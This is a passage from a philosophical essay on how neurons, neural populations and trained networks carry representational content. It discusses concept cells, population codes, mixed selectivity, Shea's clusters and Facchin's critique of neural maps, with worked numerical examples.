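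To show that it isn't necessary, Cappelen and Dever imagine a speaker whose brain contains a module with the rules of grammar. The speaker usually produces sentences using shortcuts, such as changing a few words in a remembered sentence, and the module occasionally checks and corrects the shortcuts. Cappelen and Dever think the speaker follows the rules of grammar, although someone who examined the speaker's brain during a conversation would find only the shortcuts. A linguist who corrected the speaker from outside could do the same job as the module. If Cappelen and Dever are right, a model might reason by logical steps even if researchers found no such steps inside it.

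They use an image classifier to argue that it isn't sufficient. Researchers may find that the image that most excites a certain unit looks like a dog's snout, and conclude that the unit represents snouts. But the image is only an arrangement of pixels, and the researchers are the ones who call it a snout. Similarly, if the neurons that became active whenever you thought about Aristotle formed the shape of Argentina, it wouldn't follow that you were thinking about Argentina.

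This is a fair criticism of relying on what an image looks like, but it works less well against experiments that change a model's states. If altering the Argentina-shaped pattern made you misplace Buenos Aires and had no effect on your other thoughts, the pattern would be a serious candidate for representing Argentina. Harding's conditions require this sort of evidence about how a system uses a pattern. Cappelen and Dever themselves allow that such evidence, together with philosophical argument, might support conclusions about content.

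Showing that a model believes something is harder than showing that it represents it. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, use Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and merely accepting it for practical purposes. A hiker who thinks it will probably stay dry may still accept that it will rain when deciding what to pack. Belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across situations, while acceptance may change with what is at stake. A probe that finds "it will rain" in a model's activations doesn't show whether the model believes this or only accepts it. Friedman and Duede would find out by changing the evidence and the stakes and observing the model's behaviour in many contexts. They would still use probes as part of a study of the whole system.

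According to Sprevak and Fallon, realists about representation usually attribute representations one at a time, so whether a system has one is largely independent of whether it has another. Shea argues that this may not work for agents, because an agent's representations have to be coherent across the whole system. Suppose one part of a robot represents a door as open and another represents it as closed. If the robot is just a collection of separate controllers, both states can have content, and one of them is wrong. If the robot is an agent, it also needs some way to detect and resolve the conflict, so we may have to attribute many representations together. This constraint applies only to agents, so it doesn't count against content in other systems.

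Kevin Mitchell wants neuroscientists to begin with the organism. In Sprevak and Fallon's summary of his proposal, neuroscientists should look for relations between an organism and its environment that are meaningful to the organism, for instance because they help or threaten its survival, instead of trying to match spikes with contents. The evidence would come from how the organism behaves and learns, and from how it evolved. For the worm, this would mean asking why it was useful to avoid the chemicals that AWB detects before asking what AWB encodes.

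Mitchell's approach fits the fish and the worm, where we couldn't say what counted as an error without saying what was good for the animal. It leaves open whether the vehicle is one cell or thousands. It also makes language models a harder case than they are for Coelho Mollo and Millière. Training may have preserved a model's states because they led to true answers, but it is much less clear that a true answer is good for the model.

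## Single neurons and neural populations in the brain

A Mauthner cell drives a fish's muscles almost directly, so a single spike can make the fish flee. No single cell in a person's temporal lobe has that much influence over what the person does. For half a century neuroscientists have disagreed about whether a single temporal lobe cell can stand for a particular person or thing, or whether only large groups of cells can.

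### Barlow's neuron doctrine

In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow argued that the single cell is the right grain for explaining perception. His *neuron doctrine* consists of five "dogmas", which amount to the following:

1. To understand the nervous system, we have to study how cells interact. Coarser and finer descriptions miss the organisation that behaviour depends on.
2. The senses represent a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible.
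3. Development and experience match the feature that excites each neuron to patterns that recur in the animal's surroundings.
4. What we perceive at any moment corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as a word does.
5. The faster such a neuron fires, the more certain it is that its feature is present.

The fourth claim attributes content to single cells. A few high-level cells together represent a scene, much as a few words make a sentence, so the claim doesn't require a separate cell for each scene. The doctrine is therefore compatible with a sparse code, provided that each active cell has a meaning by itself.

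Two other scientists had proposed similar cells in the 1960s, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. Jerome Lettvin imagined a "grandmother cell" that responds to the sight of one's grandmother. Jerzy Konorski proposed "gnostic" cells, or possibly small assemblies of cells, that represent categories of objects. Both ideas were hard to test until researchers could record from single cells in people.

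### Concept cells

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where the seizures begin. While the electrodes are in place, researchers can show the patients pictures and record from nearby cells. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings of this kind from the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. In eight patients, the researchers recorded nearly 1,000 signals, each from one cell or a few cells that the electrode couldn't separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and about fifty responded to different pictures of the same person or thing.

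*Perceptual and contextual awareness* reports that the most famous of these cells fired in response to seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 pictures of other celebrities, animals and places. Such cells, now called *concept cells*, can also respond to a person's written name and to the name spoken by a synthetic voice. A photograph and a spoken name share no shape or colour, so a cell that responds to both can't simply be detecting a visual feature such as a hairstyle. Concept cells fire about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, and the firing of cells in the same region varies with what the patient consciously sees. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a cell that responded to Halle Berry even when she was masked as Catwoman.

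These cells are the best evidence for Barlow's fourth claim, but they don't form a code with one cell per person. The Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, but not to pictures of Aniston beside Brad Pitt. A cell that fired to Oprah Winfrey's face and name also fired, more weakly, to Whoopi Goldberg. *A theory of the brain*, which defends single-cell coding, mentions one cell that responded to both the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower, and another that responded to both a spider and a snake.

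The discovery of an Aniston cell is also evidence against a code in which only one cell responds to each familiar person or thing. If the region had a billion cells and used such a code, researchers who recorded from 50 cells while showing pictures of 100 familiar people and things would have about a five in a million chance of finding a match (100 × 50 / 1,000,000,000). They found matches regularly, so many cells must respond to each person. Stephen Waydo and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a typical picture activates about 0.54% of the cells. If a patient knows 10,000 people and things, each cell would then respond to about 54 of them.

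Such a cell could easily seem to respond to only one person. If it has a 0.54% chance of responding to any given item, the chance that it stays silent for 80 others is 0.9946⁸⁰, or about 65%. So even if all the Aniston cells responded to dozens of other things, about two-thirds of them would respond to none of the 80 other pictures in a test.

In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) treat these cells as building blocks for memories of particular events. They contrast them with the more distributed representations in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which support general knowledge. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, Rey, Gori and colleagues similarly argue that the cells tend to leave out sensory detail, which the neocortex has to supply. If this is right, one cell may be part of a memory of meeting someone without representing what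 the person looked like.

Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, found that cells did not change their response from one event to another, although cells that help to store events might be expected to. This supports the case for content in single cells, because we can say what a cell's firing indicates without knowing the rest of the situation. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports that concept cells later become active again in sleep, in a way that reflects what an event contained but not the order in which things happened.

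All of this evidence comes from recordings. It strongly supports Harding's information condition but is much weaker evidence about use and error. When the Aniston cell fires in response to a picture of Kudrow, the firing may be an error that represents Kudrow as Aniston, or it may correctly contribute to a thought about *Friends*. To find out, we would have to know how the rest of the brain uses the signal, and nobody has silenced a patient's Aniston cells to see whether the patient forgets her.

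### A direction carried by four cells

Many neurons respond to a much wider range of stimuli than concept cells do. Suppose four cells respond to the direction in which something moves, where 0 degrees is to the right and 90 degrees is up. Each cell fires fastest for one direction θᵢ, and for any direction θ its rate is

rᵢ = 10 + 10 cos(θ − θᵢ)

spikes per second. If the object moves at 30 degrees, the rates are as follows:

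| Cell | Fires fastest at | Rate at 30° | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0° | 18.66 | right |
| Second | 90° | 15.00 | up |
| Third | 180° | 1.34 | left |
| Fourth | 270° | 5.00 | down |

We can't work out the direction from the second cell's rate alone, because the cell would also fire at 15 spikes per second if the object moved at 150 degrees. To combine the cells' rates, we draw an arrow for each cell in its best direction, with a length equal to its rate, and add the arrows. The sum goes 18.66 − 1.34 = 17.32 to the right and 15 − 5 = 10 up, so it points at exactly 30 degrees. Neuroscientists call this sum the *population vector*. The method works for every direction, because r₁ − r₃ = 20 cos θ and r₂ − r₄ = 20 sin θ.

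Barlow's fifth claim fits this code badly. If a cell's firing rate indicated how certain its feature was, the first cell would signal that the object was almost certainly moving right, and the second that it was probably moving up. Neither cell signals this. The four rates together give the object's direction exactly, so it makes more sense to treat each rate as a contribution to the sum than as a separate signal.

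The first two cells are enough to fix the direction, since cos θ = (r₁ − 10)/10 and sin θ = (r₂ − 10)/10. But if the animal becomes more alert and every cell fires five spikes per second faster, those two cells give a direction of about 36 degrees, while the four-cell sum still gives 30 because the increase cancels out. Both readings use real information, so whether the vehicle is two cells or four depends on how later cells combine the rates.

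A population code doesn't show that its members lack content either. The calculation works only because each cell has its own best direction, and someone who thinks single cells have content could say that 15 spikes per second from the second cell mean *60 degrees from straight up*. This signal is ambiguous, because it would be true at both 30 and 150 degrees. They would still have to show that something in the brain uses it separately, since the animal may use only the sum.

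In *How Neurons Mean*, Eliasmith (2000) holds that both single neurons and populations can have content, with neurons as *basic* vehicles and populations as *higher-order* vehicles. The theory, developed with Charles Anderson and others, describes how neurons encode a quantity in their firing and how one can decode it, usually by multiplying each neuron's firing rate by a fixed weight and adding the results. Here, decoding the direction means adding the four arrows and dividing the sum by 20, which gives an arrow of length 1.

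A later cell can respond to the direction carried by the population without any part of the brain drawing the arrows. Suppose the cell should respond most strongly to movement at 45 degrees. If we weight its connections from the first two cells by about 0.035 and from the other two by −0.035, its total input is cos(θ − 45°), which is greatest at 45 degrees. No single earlier cell specifies that direction. According to *Representation in the Brain* (Roy, Perlovsky and colleagues, 2018), Christian Balkenius and Peter Gärdenfors similarly argue that a psychological space, such as that of colour, can emerge from a population without being explicit in any individual neuron.

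Eliasmith's distinction explains how a population's content depends on its members' tuning, but not when a neuron's tuning is enough to give the neuron content of its own. For that, we still need evidence about what the system uses.

### Silencing part of a population

Some of the best evidence of this sort comes from rapid eye movements, or *saccades*. The superior colliculus, in the midbrain, contains a map in which each place corresponds to a saccade of a particular direction and size. Cells there are broadly tuned, so a large patch of the map becomes active before every saccade. In 1988, Choongkil Lee, William Rohrer and David Sparks used a local anaesthetic to silence small parts of this map in monkeys.

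Silencing the most active cells, at the centre of the active patch, slowed the saccade, but the eyes still landed close to the target. They should have missed it if those cells alone determined the saccade. Saccades to neighbouring targets did miss, in directions that depended on which side of the patch was silenced.

We can reproduce this pattern by averaging. Suppose a target at 10 degrees from the centre of gaze activates cells for saccades of 8, 10 and 12 degrees at rates of 5, 10 and 5. The weighted average is 10. For targets at 8 and 12 degrees, the same pattern of rates shifts along the map. Now we silence only the cells for 10 degrees:

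| Target | Active cells | Average with all cells | Average without the 10° cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8° | 6°, 8°, 10° | 8° | 7.3° |
| 10° | 8°, 10°, 12° | 10° | 10° |
| 12° | 10°, 12°, 14° | 12° | 12.7° |

Lee and colleagues found that the smaller saccade fell short and the larger one went too far. If the eyes followed a simple sum instead of an average, silencing cells would always have made the saccade smaller, and the saccade to the 10-degree target would have shrunk by half.

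This experiment changes the population's average, and the eyes make the particular mistake we would expect from that change. This shows more than that the collicular cells matter, and is much closer to evidence of content than crashing Donkey Kong is. The content is presumably an instruction, such as *move the eyes 10 degrees to the right*, and belongs to the patch of active cells as a whole. But the experiment doesn't rule out that single cells also give less precise instructions, since the average depends on which saccade each cell corresponds to.

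### Stimulating one cell, or a few

Removing one cell from a large population usually has little effect, so in a study reported in 2008, Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht added spikes to single cells instead. They first trained rats to lick for a reward when they felt a weak electric current in the part of the cortex that responds to whiskers. Then they made a single cell there fire a short burst of spikes. The rats licked more often than on trials without stimulation, with an extra response in about 5% of trials on average. The effect varied greatly between cells and was stronger for those that seemed to be inhibitory.

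So one cortical cell can affect what a rat does, even in a region with so many cells. But we can't conclude that the cell's firing means anything by itself. The extra spikes may have worked by altering the activity of thousands of other cells. The rats had also learned to report any unusual activity, so their licking isn't evidence that they felt a touch on a particular whisker.

In a follow-up by Guy Doron and colleagues (2014), rats detected irregular trains of spikes in excitatory cells more easily than regular ones, while the number of spikes made no clear difference. Describing these cells only by their number of spikes would therefore group together patterns that the rat's brain responds to differently. Spike timing affects how easily the rat detects the spikes, but this difference in effect need not be a difference in content.

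Henry Dalgleish and colleagues (2020) measured how many neurons must be activated for a mouse to notice. They made neurons in the same part of the cortex sensitive to light and used a laser to activate chosen groups. The mice could detect the activation of about 14 cells, and their performance stopped improving at about 37. These numbers don't give the size of a representation, because the mice could have detected that a few cells were active without getting any information from which cells they were. The threshold also changed with training, so it depends partly on what the animal has learned to notice.

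An experiment in the hippocampus the same year comes closer to testing whether cells carry content. Nick Robinson and colleagues let mice run along a virtual track with a reward at one location and identified the place cells that fired there. They then activated a small number of these cells while the mouse was somewhere else, and the mouse became more likely to lick as if it had reached the reward. The researchers knew what the cells normally indicated, activated them in the wrong place, and saw the mistake they would expect if the cells represented location. This is good evidence that a small group of place cells carries content about location. But since the researchers activated the cells together, the result doesn't show whether a single cell carries any of that content alone.

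Sometimes how cells fire together matters as much as which cells fire. El-Gaby, Reeve and colleagues, in *An emergent neural coactivity code for dynamic memory*, report that some cells encode information in their precisely synchronised activity. They manipulated how neurons communicate and found that animals need this code for memories they can learn quickly and recall flexibly. A researcher who listed each cell's firing rate would miss this vehicle, just as we would miss the signal in the exclusive-or pair if we looked at one cell at a time.

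### Mixed selectivity

In many parts of the brain, a single cell's firing depends on several unrelated things. A cell might fire faster when dots on a screen move left, when most of them are red, and when the animal is about to look to one side. Neuroscientists call this *mixed selectivity*, and it makes it hard to give each cell a single meaning, like that of a word.

Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) argued that mixed selectivity is useful. Suppose an animal should press a lever if it sees a light or hears a tone, but not if both occur (an exclusive-or rule). Let a be the activity of a cell that responds to the light and b the activity of a cell that responds to the tone, each either 1 or 0. A later cell can't compute the rule just by weighting and adding a and b. But if a third cell has the activity c = a × b, the sum a + b − 2c is 1 in exactly the cases where the animal should press.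 The third cell's response is *nonlinear*, because it isn't the sum of a response to the light and a response to the tone. With more varied nonlinear cells, a simple later cell can learn more rules.

In recordings from monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects, Rigotti's team could decode every relevant aspect of the task from the population, even after removing each cell's separate preference for that aspect. The population's activity varied along many independent dimensions when the monkeys were right and along fewer when they made mistakes. The number of dimensions is a property of the whole population, not of any single cell. The Kempner Institute's *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* describes more recent work in which four geometric properties of a population's activity together predict how well what it has learned will generalise to new situations.

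Mixed selectivity doesn't show that single cells lack content, though. The third cell in the example fires only when the light and the tone occur together, so *light and tone together* is a good candidate for its content. A cell that looks mixed to an experimenter who varies motion and colour may be specific to some combination the experimenter hasn't thought of. With more complicated cells, however, the combination may matter only through what the population does.

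### Burnston's case against separate parts

The most influential example of mixed selectivity in this debate comes from Valerio Mante and colleagues (2013), who recorded from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw a field of moving red and green dots. Depending on a cue, it had to look at one of two targets to report either which way most of the dots were moving or which colour was more common. The same dots could therefore require opposite responses.

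Most of the cells had mixed selectivity for motion, colour, cue and choice. To see whether the population's activity separated these variables, the researchers used *principal components analysis*, which finds the directions in activation space along which activity varies most. They then found an axis for each variable within the first 12 of these directions. Motion and colour each moved the population's state along their own axis, whether or not they were relevant, but only the relevant one consistently moved it along the choice axis.

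Shea takes this system to have one vehicle that represents the cue and another that varies in both motion and colour. Later processing turns them into a state that determines the choice. Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, objects to a picture that he calls *algorithmic homuncularism*, which makes two assumptions:

- Each content in an algorithm has a distinct part of the brain as its vehicle.
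- Each step of the algorithm corresponds to a causal interaction between those parts.

Burnston asks why we should count one input vehicle with two dimensions rather than two vehicles, or one vehicle with three dimensions that include the cue. To choose, we would need to find parts of the population that each carried one of these contents, but the same cells respond to all of them. Dividing the process into stages is no easier, because every state of the population has a position on every axis, so the population never has a position for motion without also having one for choice.

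Burnston also discusses a case in which single cells seemed to have clear contents. When monkeys choose between rewards, the firing of some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex varies with the value of the chosen option. Laurence Hunt and colleagues (2015) found that activity across the whole region rose faster in some trials than in others, and faster when the values were high. Once they took this speed into account, the chosen value explained nothing more about how the cells fired. The cells' tuning may therefore have been a by-product of how quickly the population reached a decision, rather than a representation of the result. Cells that varied with the value of a particular option kept their tuning when speed was taken into account.

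Erin Rich and Joni Wallis (2016) tracked which option's value the population reflected from moment to moment. Before the monkey chose, the population switched between the values of the two available pictures, and it never reflected the value of a picture that wasn't on offer. It switched more times when the values were close, and the monkeys took longer on trials with more switches. This fits the idea that the monkey considers each option in turn, with the same population carrying different contents at different times.

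One of Shea's replies is that treating the cue and the dots as one vehicle would hide an important part of how the system performs its task. Burnston answers that this shows only which description is more helpful to us, not that the brain has separate parts for the two contents. Another of Shea's replies is that we could treat the whole population as one step in a larger process, with other areas supplying the inputs. Burnston doubts this too, because mixed selectivity is also common in those areas.

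His argument works well against the assumption that different contents need different cells. But principal components analysis can't show that the brain uses the whole population to represent each state just because the method describes each state that way. It describes whatever cells researchers put into it, and here they combined cells that they had mostly recorded separately. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Representation biases* that trained networks can learn to represent simple features more strongly and consistently than other features. If brains do the same, the directions with the most variance may reflect the simplest features, which aren't necessarily those that matter most to the task.

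An axis that separates motion from colour also does not have to be the brain's own vehicle for motion. On Mante's axes, information about motion and colour appeared to fade late in each trial. A later analysis by Mikio Aoi and colleagues (2020) found that it remained available along other directions. A researcher who took Mante's axes to be the vehicles would have wrongly concluded that the monkey's brain had lost the information.

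Burnston keeps the idea of representation, and proposes that a system has distinct vehicles for several contents if changes in each vehicle have distinct effects on how the system's activity unfolds and those effects help it perform its task. The vehicles can then overlap completely, as two waves can pass through the same water. In a network that Mante's team trained as a model, a brief pulse of motion shifted the choice when motion was relevant and wore off when it wasn't, and the same was true of colour. In the model, at least, motion and colour therefore had distinct effects in the same units.

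The population's pattern of activity also corresponds to the structure of the task, which Burnston takes to support treating it as a representation. *Neural Representations Unobserved* argues, by contrast, that nobody has observed a map-like representation of this kind in neural activity at any scale. Burnston limits his claim to vehicles closely tied to what the animal is perceiving and doing, and he leaves open whether the brain has anything like the content of a sentence.

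### One population with many contents

Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, draw a more radical conclusion from the same experiment. They think that neuroscience is replacing the neuron doctrine with a *population doctrine*, on which groups of neurons are the basic units of representation and computation. They illustrate it with two neurons whose firing depends on two features of the world, X and Y:

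n₁ = ½X + ½Y

n₂ = ½X − ½Y

Neither neuron alone determines X or Y, but n₁ + n₂ = X and n₁ − n₂ = Y. Hacohen and Vishne conclude that the representational vehicle is the whole population, which tracks both X and Y with the same set of states. In Mante's experiment, the population likewise represents both motion and colour.

The example is less decisive about single neurons than it looks. If X and Y are each 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability, n₁ still carries half a bit about X. Suppose X is the loudness of a sound at the left ear and Y its loudness at the right. Then n₁ is exactly the average loudness, and n₂ is half the difference between the ears, which helps to locate the sound. If the animal uses n₂ to turn its head, n₂ alone has useful content, even though we need both neurons to recover the loudness at one ear.

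Hacohen and Vishne's main argument is about whether content depends on us. They hold that representation is *exclusive*, so that to represent X is to represent only X. On this view, a neuron that represents red misrepresents if it fires strongly for anything else. So one vehicle can represent both motion and colour only relative to two different things, just as a famous drawing depicts a duck when seen one way and a rabbit when seen another.

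One could reply that nature supplies these two things, perhaps because evolution gave the population two functions or because two other parts of the brain respond to it in different ways. Hacohen and Vishne answer that the two functions come together in nature, and that only researchers single one out, when they decide to study motion or colour. They conclude that the contents in neuroscientists' explanations depend partly on the researchers' interests, but they don't extend this conclusion to people's thoughts.

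It is hard to see why nature would have to determine just one function. A dot on a map can show where a town is by its location and how many people live there by its size, and its location can be right without our ignoring its size. Similarly, we could treat the neural population's position along the motion axis as one vehicle and its position along the colour axis as another. Each vehicle then has a single content, although both belong to the same cells. Hacohen and Vishne themselves note that when the axes are perpendicular, a population can misrepresent one feature while representing the other correctly.

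This reply needs a reason to count only a few directions as vehicles, since a population's activity has a position along infinitely many. Hacohen and Vishne are right if the reason is that researchers find those directions interesting. But if the reason is that other cells respond to those directions and the animal depends on the result, the contents don't depend on anyone's interests. Researchers would have to trace the connections to find out whether this is so, and the recordings from Mante's monkeys don't show those connections.

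### Latent structures

Both sides of these debates usually assume that the vehicles are patterns of spikes. In a 2026 paper that Sprevak and Fallon summarise, Burnston and Tomás Ryan suggest that claims about neural representation should instead be about *latent structures* that govern how the whole organism behaves. Such structures could take many physical forms, and for some of them, what any single neuron responds to would hardly matter.

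Memory gives this proposal some plausibility. Anna can go for hours without thinking about her brother, and his name will still bring his face to mind. If something in her brain represents him during those hours, the strengths of the connections between her neurons are a better candidate than a constant pattern of spikes. Some theories of the *engram*, the physical trace of a memory, take this view. A recording of every spike during those hours might contain no sign of the memory.

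A defender of concept cells could accept all this and still hold that when Anna thinks of her brother, certain cells represent him by firing. Stored connections would then explain why those cells respond to him. Burnston and Ryan would presumably reply that the firing is only one way in which the stored structure affects behaviour. But their proposal also allows for small vehicles. If a structure counts as a vehicle because it governs what the whole organism does, a fish's connections to and from one Mauthner cell could qualify, as could a network of millions of neurons.

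## Finding the same vehicle again in another network or brain

Anna and her mother can both recognise Anna's brother, but we can't pair off the neurons in their brains. To say that the same kind of vehicle represents him in both, we need a rule for when two patterns of activity count as the same kind. Any such rule ignores some differences between the patterns, so choosing a rule also means choosing how finely to distinguish vehicles.

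The same problem arises in trained networks, where researchers can measure everything. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, notes that two networks with the same architecture usually end up with very different weights, even if they learn the same task from the same examples, because the weights depend on their random starting values and on the order of the examples. A given unit in one network may have no counterpart in the other, yet both networks give the right answers, often for examples that neither was trained on.

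### Comparing distances

In the 1990s the philosopher Paul Churchland defended *state-space semantics*, the view that a pattern of activation gets its content from its position in activation space. He first defined position as distance along each axis, so every unit contributed its own meaning. In 1998 he proposed instead that a point's content depends on where it lies relative to the other points that have content, and on its causal relations to stable features of the environment. On this view, two networks could have the same contents even if they had no units in common.

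Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied in 1999 that spaces with different numbers of units can't match. Each extra unit, they argued, adds a dimension of meaning, just as *wet and potable and H₂O* differs in meaning from *wet and potable*. This assumes that units are what give a space its dimensions of meaning, and Churchland's new proposal doesn't need that assumption. We can compare the distances between points without giving the axes any meaning at all. Suppose that three colour samples produce these activations in a layer of two units and in a layer of three:

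| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) |
| Orange | (0.8, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.7, 0.2) |
| Blue | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.1, 0.8) |
| Red to orange | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Orange to blue | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Red to blue | 1.13 | 1.27 |

The activations have little in common, but in both networks red and orange are the closest pair and red and blue the most distant. Churchland's proposal drew on 2000 work by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell that compared networks in this way. According to Shea, they trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, using 1 to 96 input units, and gave each network a single hidden layer of 1 to 10 units. For each network, they ranked every pair of samples by distance in the hidden layer, then compared the networks' rankings using a score from −1 (opposite) to +1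 (identical).

With only three samples, two networks would match by chance one time in six. With 627 samples there are 196,251 pairs to rank, and the scores were still high for all the networks with at least three hidden units. The activations in the input layers did not match, so the networks must have acquired the shared arrangement through training. However, Michael Dawson and colleagues found networks that had learned the same task but arranged their points quite differently.

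We also can't work out what a point represents from distances alone. If the points for red, green and blue were all equally far apart, we could swap any two of them without changing any of the distances. Laakso and Cottrell avoided this problem by giving every network the same samples, so they knew which point in one network corresponded to which point in another. Churchland has to appeal to causal relations with the environment to solve the same problem.

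Fodor and Lepore also objected that it makes no sense to call two contents similar unless contents can be identical. Shea accepts this but doesn't think it undermines Churchland's theory, because two networks would have identical arrangements if they started with the same weights and saw the same examples in the same order. This hardly ever happens, so a theory like Churchland's needs a measure of similarity to explain what different networks have in common.

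Francisco Calvo Garzón raised a better objection, that networks might represent the same things in different arrangements. For example, one network might put its group of green samples next to the blue ones, and another might put its green group next to the red ones. Laakso and Cottrell's score would then be low, although both networks had a group for green. Shea concludes that a high score is strong evidence that networks with the same training share content, but a low score doesn't show that their contents differ.

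### Shea's clusters

After training, the points for different examples often fall into fairly separate *clusters*. Shea proposed in a 2007 article that these clusters are the vehicles. In NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to turn English spelling into speech sounds, the points for vowels and consonants fell into two broad clusters with smaller ones inside them. Training did not explicitly require the hidden layer to separate vowels from consonants. The distinction was an intermediate step towards classifying the individual sounds.

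Shea argues that a cluster's content is the property that its examples share and that distinguishes them from examples in other clusters. The property must also be relevant to the network's task, in that it could help explain the network's correct answers. This rules out gerrymandered properties such as *red or blue or green or yellow*, but it relies on a distinction between natural and unnatural properties that Shea leaves to other philosophers. If a new example falls into the vowel cluster but isn't a vowel, the network misrepresents it and usually gives a wrong answer as a result.

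Shea attributes content to clusters mainly because they help explain how networks handle new examples. A new word may produce a pattern of activation that has never occurred before, but if the pattern falls into the vowel cluster, the later layer can process it as it processed earlier vowels. The output will be correct if the new example shares the relevant property with the old ones. Clusters can also help explain failures. In an often-told case that nobody published at the time, a network learned to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks and then failed on a new batch. The original photographs of tanks were taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned to detect the difference in light.

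This gives hidden layers content only if the network's outputs already have content. In Shea's examples, the outputs mean what the modeller trained them to mean. For an animal, he suggests that evolution or learning might determine what the outputs mean, which again raises the questions about function and reward that arise for senders and receivers.

### Four conditions on a vehicle

Shea sets four conditions that a way of sorting a network's states into vehicles should meet:

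1. It captures something about how the network performs its task.
2. It abstracts from particular weights and particular patterns of activation.
3. Different networks that have learned the same task can share it.
4. It helps to explain why the network performs correctly on new examples.

We can apply these to a single hidden unit, a cluster and the exact state of a whole layer:

| Condition | Single unit | Cluster | Exact state of the layer |
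|---|---|---|---|
| How the task is done | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Abstracts from details | No | Yes | No |
| Shared by other networks | Rarely | Often | No |
| Explains new successes | Rarely | Yes, if new examples fall into it | No |

A single unit does badly because its role depends on one network's weights, although a cluster sometimes lines up with one unit, and each output unit in Shea's examples counts as a cluster by itself. The exact state of the layer determines the answer, but a new example produces a new state, so we can't use that state to explain why the network should get the new example right. The arrangement of all the layer's points does better on the second and third conditions, as Laakso and Cottrell showed. But the arrangement is the same whichever example we present, so it can't alone explain why the network calls one sample red and another blue.

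Clusters do well in the table, but partly because Shea designed the conditions and the proposal together. He argues that nearness is what matters to a network because nearby points are similar inputs to the next layer, whatever the weights are. This isn't quite right, because the weights can cancel large differences and amplify small ones. Suppose a later unit in network A adds the two activations. Red and blue, the samples furthest apart, both give 1.0, so the unit can't distinguish them. If another unit has weights of 20 and −10, red gives 17 and orange gives 13, so a threshold of 15 would separate them even though they are the closest samples. Shea allows that a network may bring distant points together at the next step. But if the weights determine which differences matter, we can't identify the vehicles from distances alone.

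The layer that represented four animals with two units is a harder case. The elephant's point, (1, 0), is as far from the cow's, (0, 1), as from the fox's, (0, −1), though the elephant shares its size with the cow and its wildness with the fox. If we look for clusters, we find four separate animals and no vehicle for size or wildness, although a later unit can easily use either. Shea mentions principal components as closely related to clusters, so he might accept directions as vehicles too. Directions could meet all four conditions, and in this layer they explain more than clusters do.

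We also have to decide how close points must be to form a cluster. Suppose we group two samples if the distance between them is less than 22% of the largest distance in the layer. Red and orange then form one cluster in network A, where the distance between them is 20% of the largest, but two in network B, where it is 24%. With a limit of 30%, the two networks would match. Shea accepts that clusters have vague boundaries, and says we may need several levels of description if differences within a cluster affect later processing. For example, if the network has to name red and orange separately, only the finer grouping explains its answers.

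### Facchin's search for neural maps

Many philosophers think the shared arrangement itself does the representing, as a map represents a city by having its parts arranged like the city's streets. Marco Facchin argues in *Neural Representations Unobserved* that neuroscientists have never observed such a *structural representation* in the brain. He uses Paweł Gładziejewski's conditions for one: the vehicle must resemble its target in structure, this resemblance must guide what the system does, it must be able to do so when the target is absent, and the system must be able to detect errors.

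The first condition is the most demanding. It requires each relevant part of the vehicle to correspond to one part of the target, and one relation among the vehicle's parts to correspond to one relation among the target's parts. On a map of Europe, for example, one dot stands for Rome and another for Paris, and the distance between the dots corresponds to the distance between the cities.

Facchin doesn't think a single neuron's response can meet this condition, because the response has no obvious parts that stand for parts of anything. A neuron in the visual cortex may fire several spikes in response to a tilted bar, but no neuroscientist claims that the first spike stands for the left end of the bar.

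Neural maps look more promising. Neighbouring cells in V1 respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, and the cells that respond to touch form a distorted map of the body. Facchin replies that the cells' positions make no difference to behaviour, because the animal would behave as before if we could move the cells without changing their connections. He also cites an experiment in which rats received infrared sensors connected to the part of the brain that contains the body map. The rats learned to use the sensors whether or not the connections matched the map's layout, though they learned faster when they did.

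Defenders of neural maps could appeal to the connections between neurons instead of their positions. Place cells for neighbouring locations tend to activate each other, and this affects what the rat's brain does. But place cells also respond to smells, textures and the timing of events, so Facchin denies that each one corresponds to a single place. He finds the same problem in the motor cortex. In one study of its development, more sites came to represent more than one limb as control of movement improved. If the resemblance guided behaviour, he argues, losing the one-to-one match should have made performance worse.

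Activation spaces fail for another reason. Facchin accepts that their structure often resembles the structure of what an animal perceives, so that similar objects produce similar patterns. But a brain region can be in only one state at a time, so the points in its activation space, unlike the dots on a map, are never all present together. He concludes that the points can't be parts of one physical vehicle, and that the space itself is an abstract set, which can't be a component of a mechanism.

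This is a good argument against calling an activation space a map in the head. It is much weaker against Shea's clusters, because Shea uses the arrangement of points to find the vehicles and not as part of what they represent. A state in the vowel cluster represents a vowel even if the cluster's position relative to other clusters corresponds to nothing. Facchin also allows that resemblance between a set of states and a set of things might help determine what each state represents, which is close to what Churchland proposed.

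### Resemblances that a system exploits

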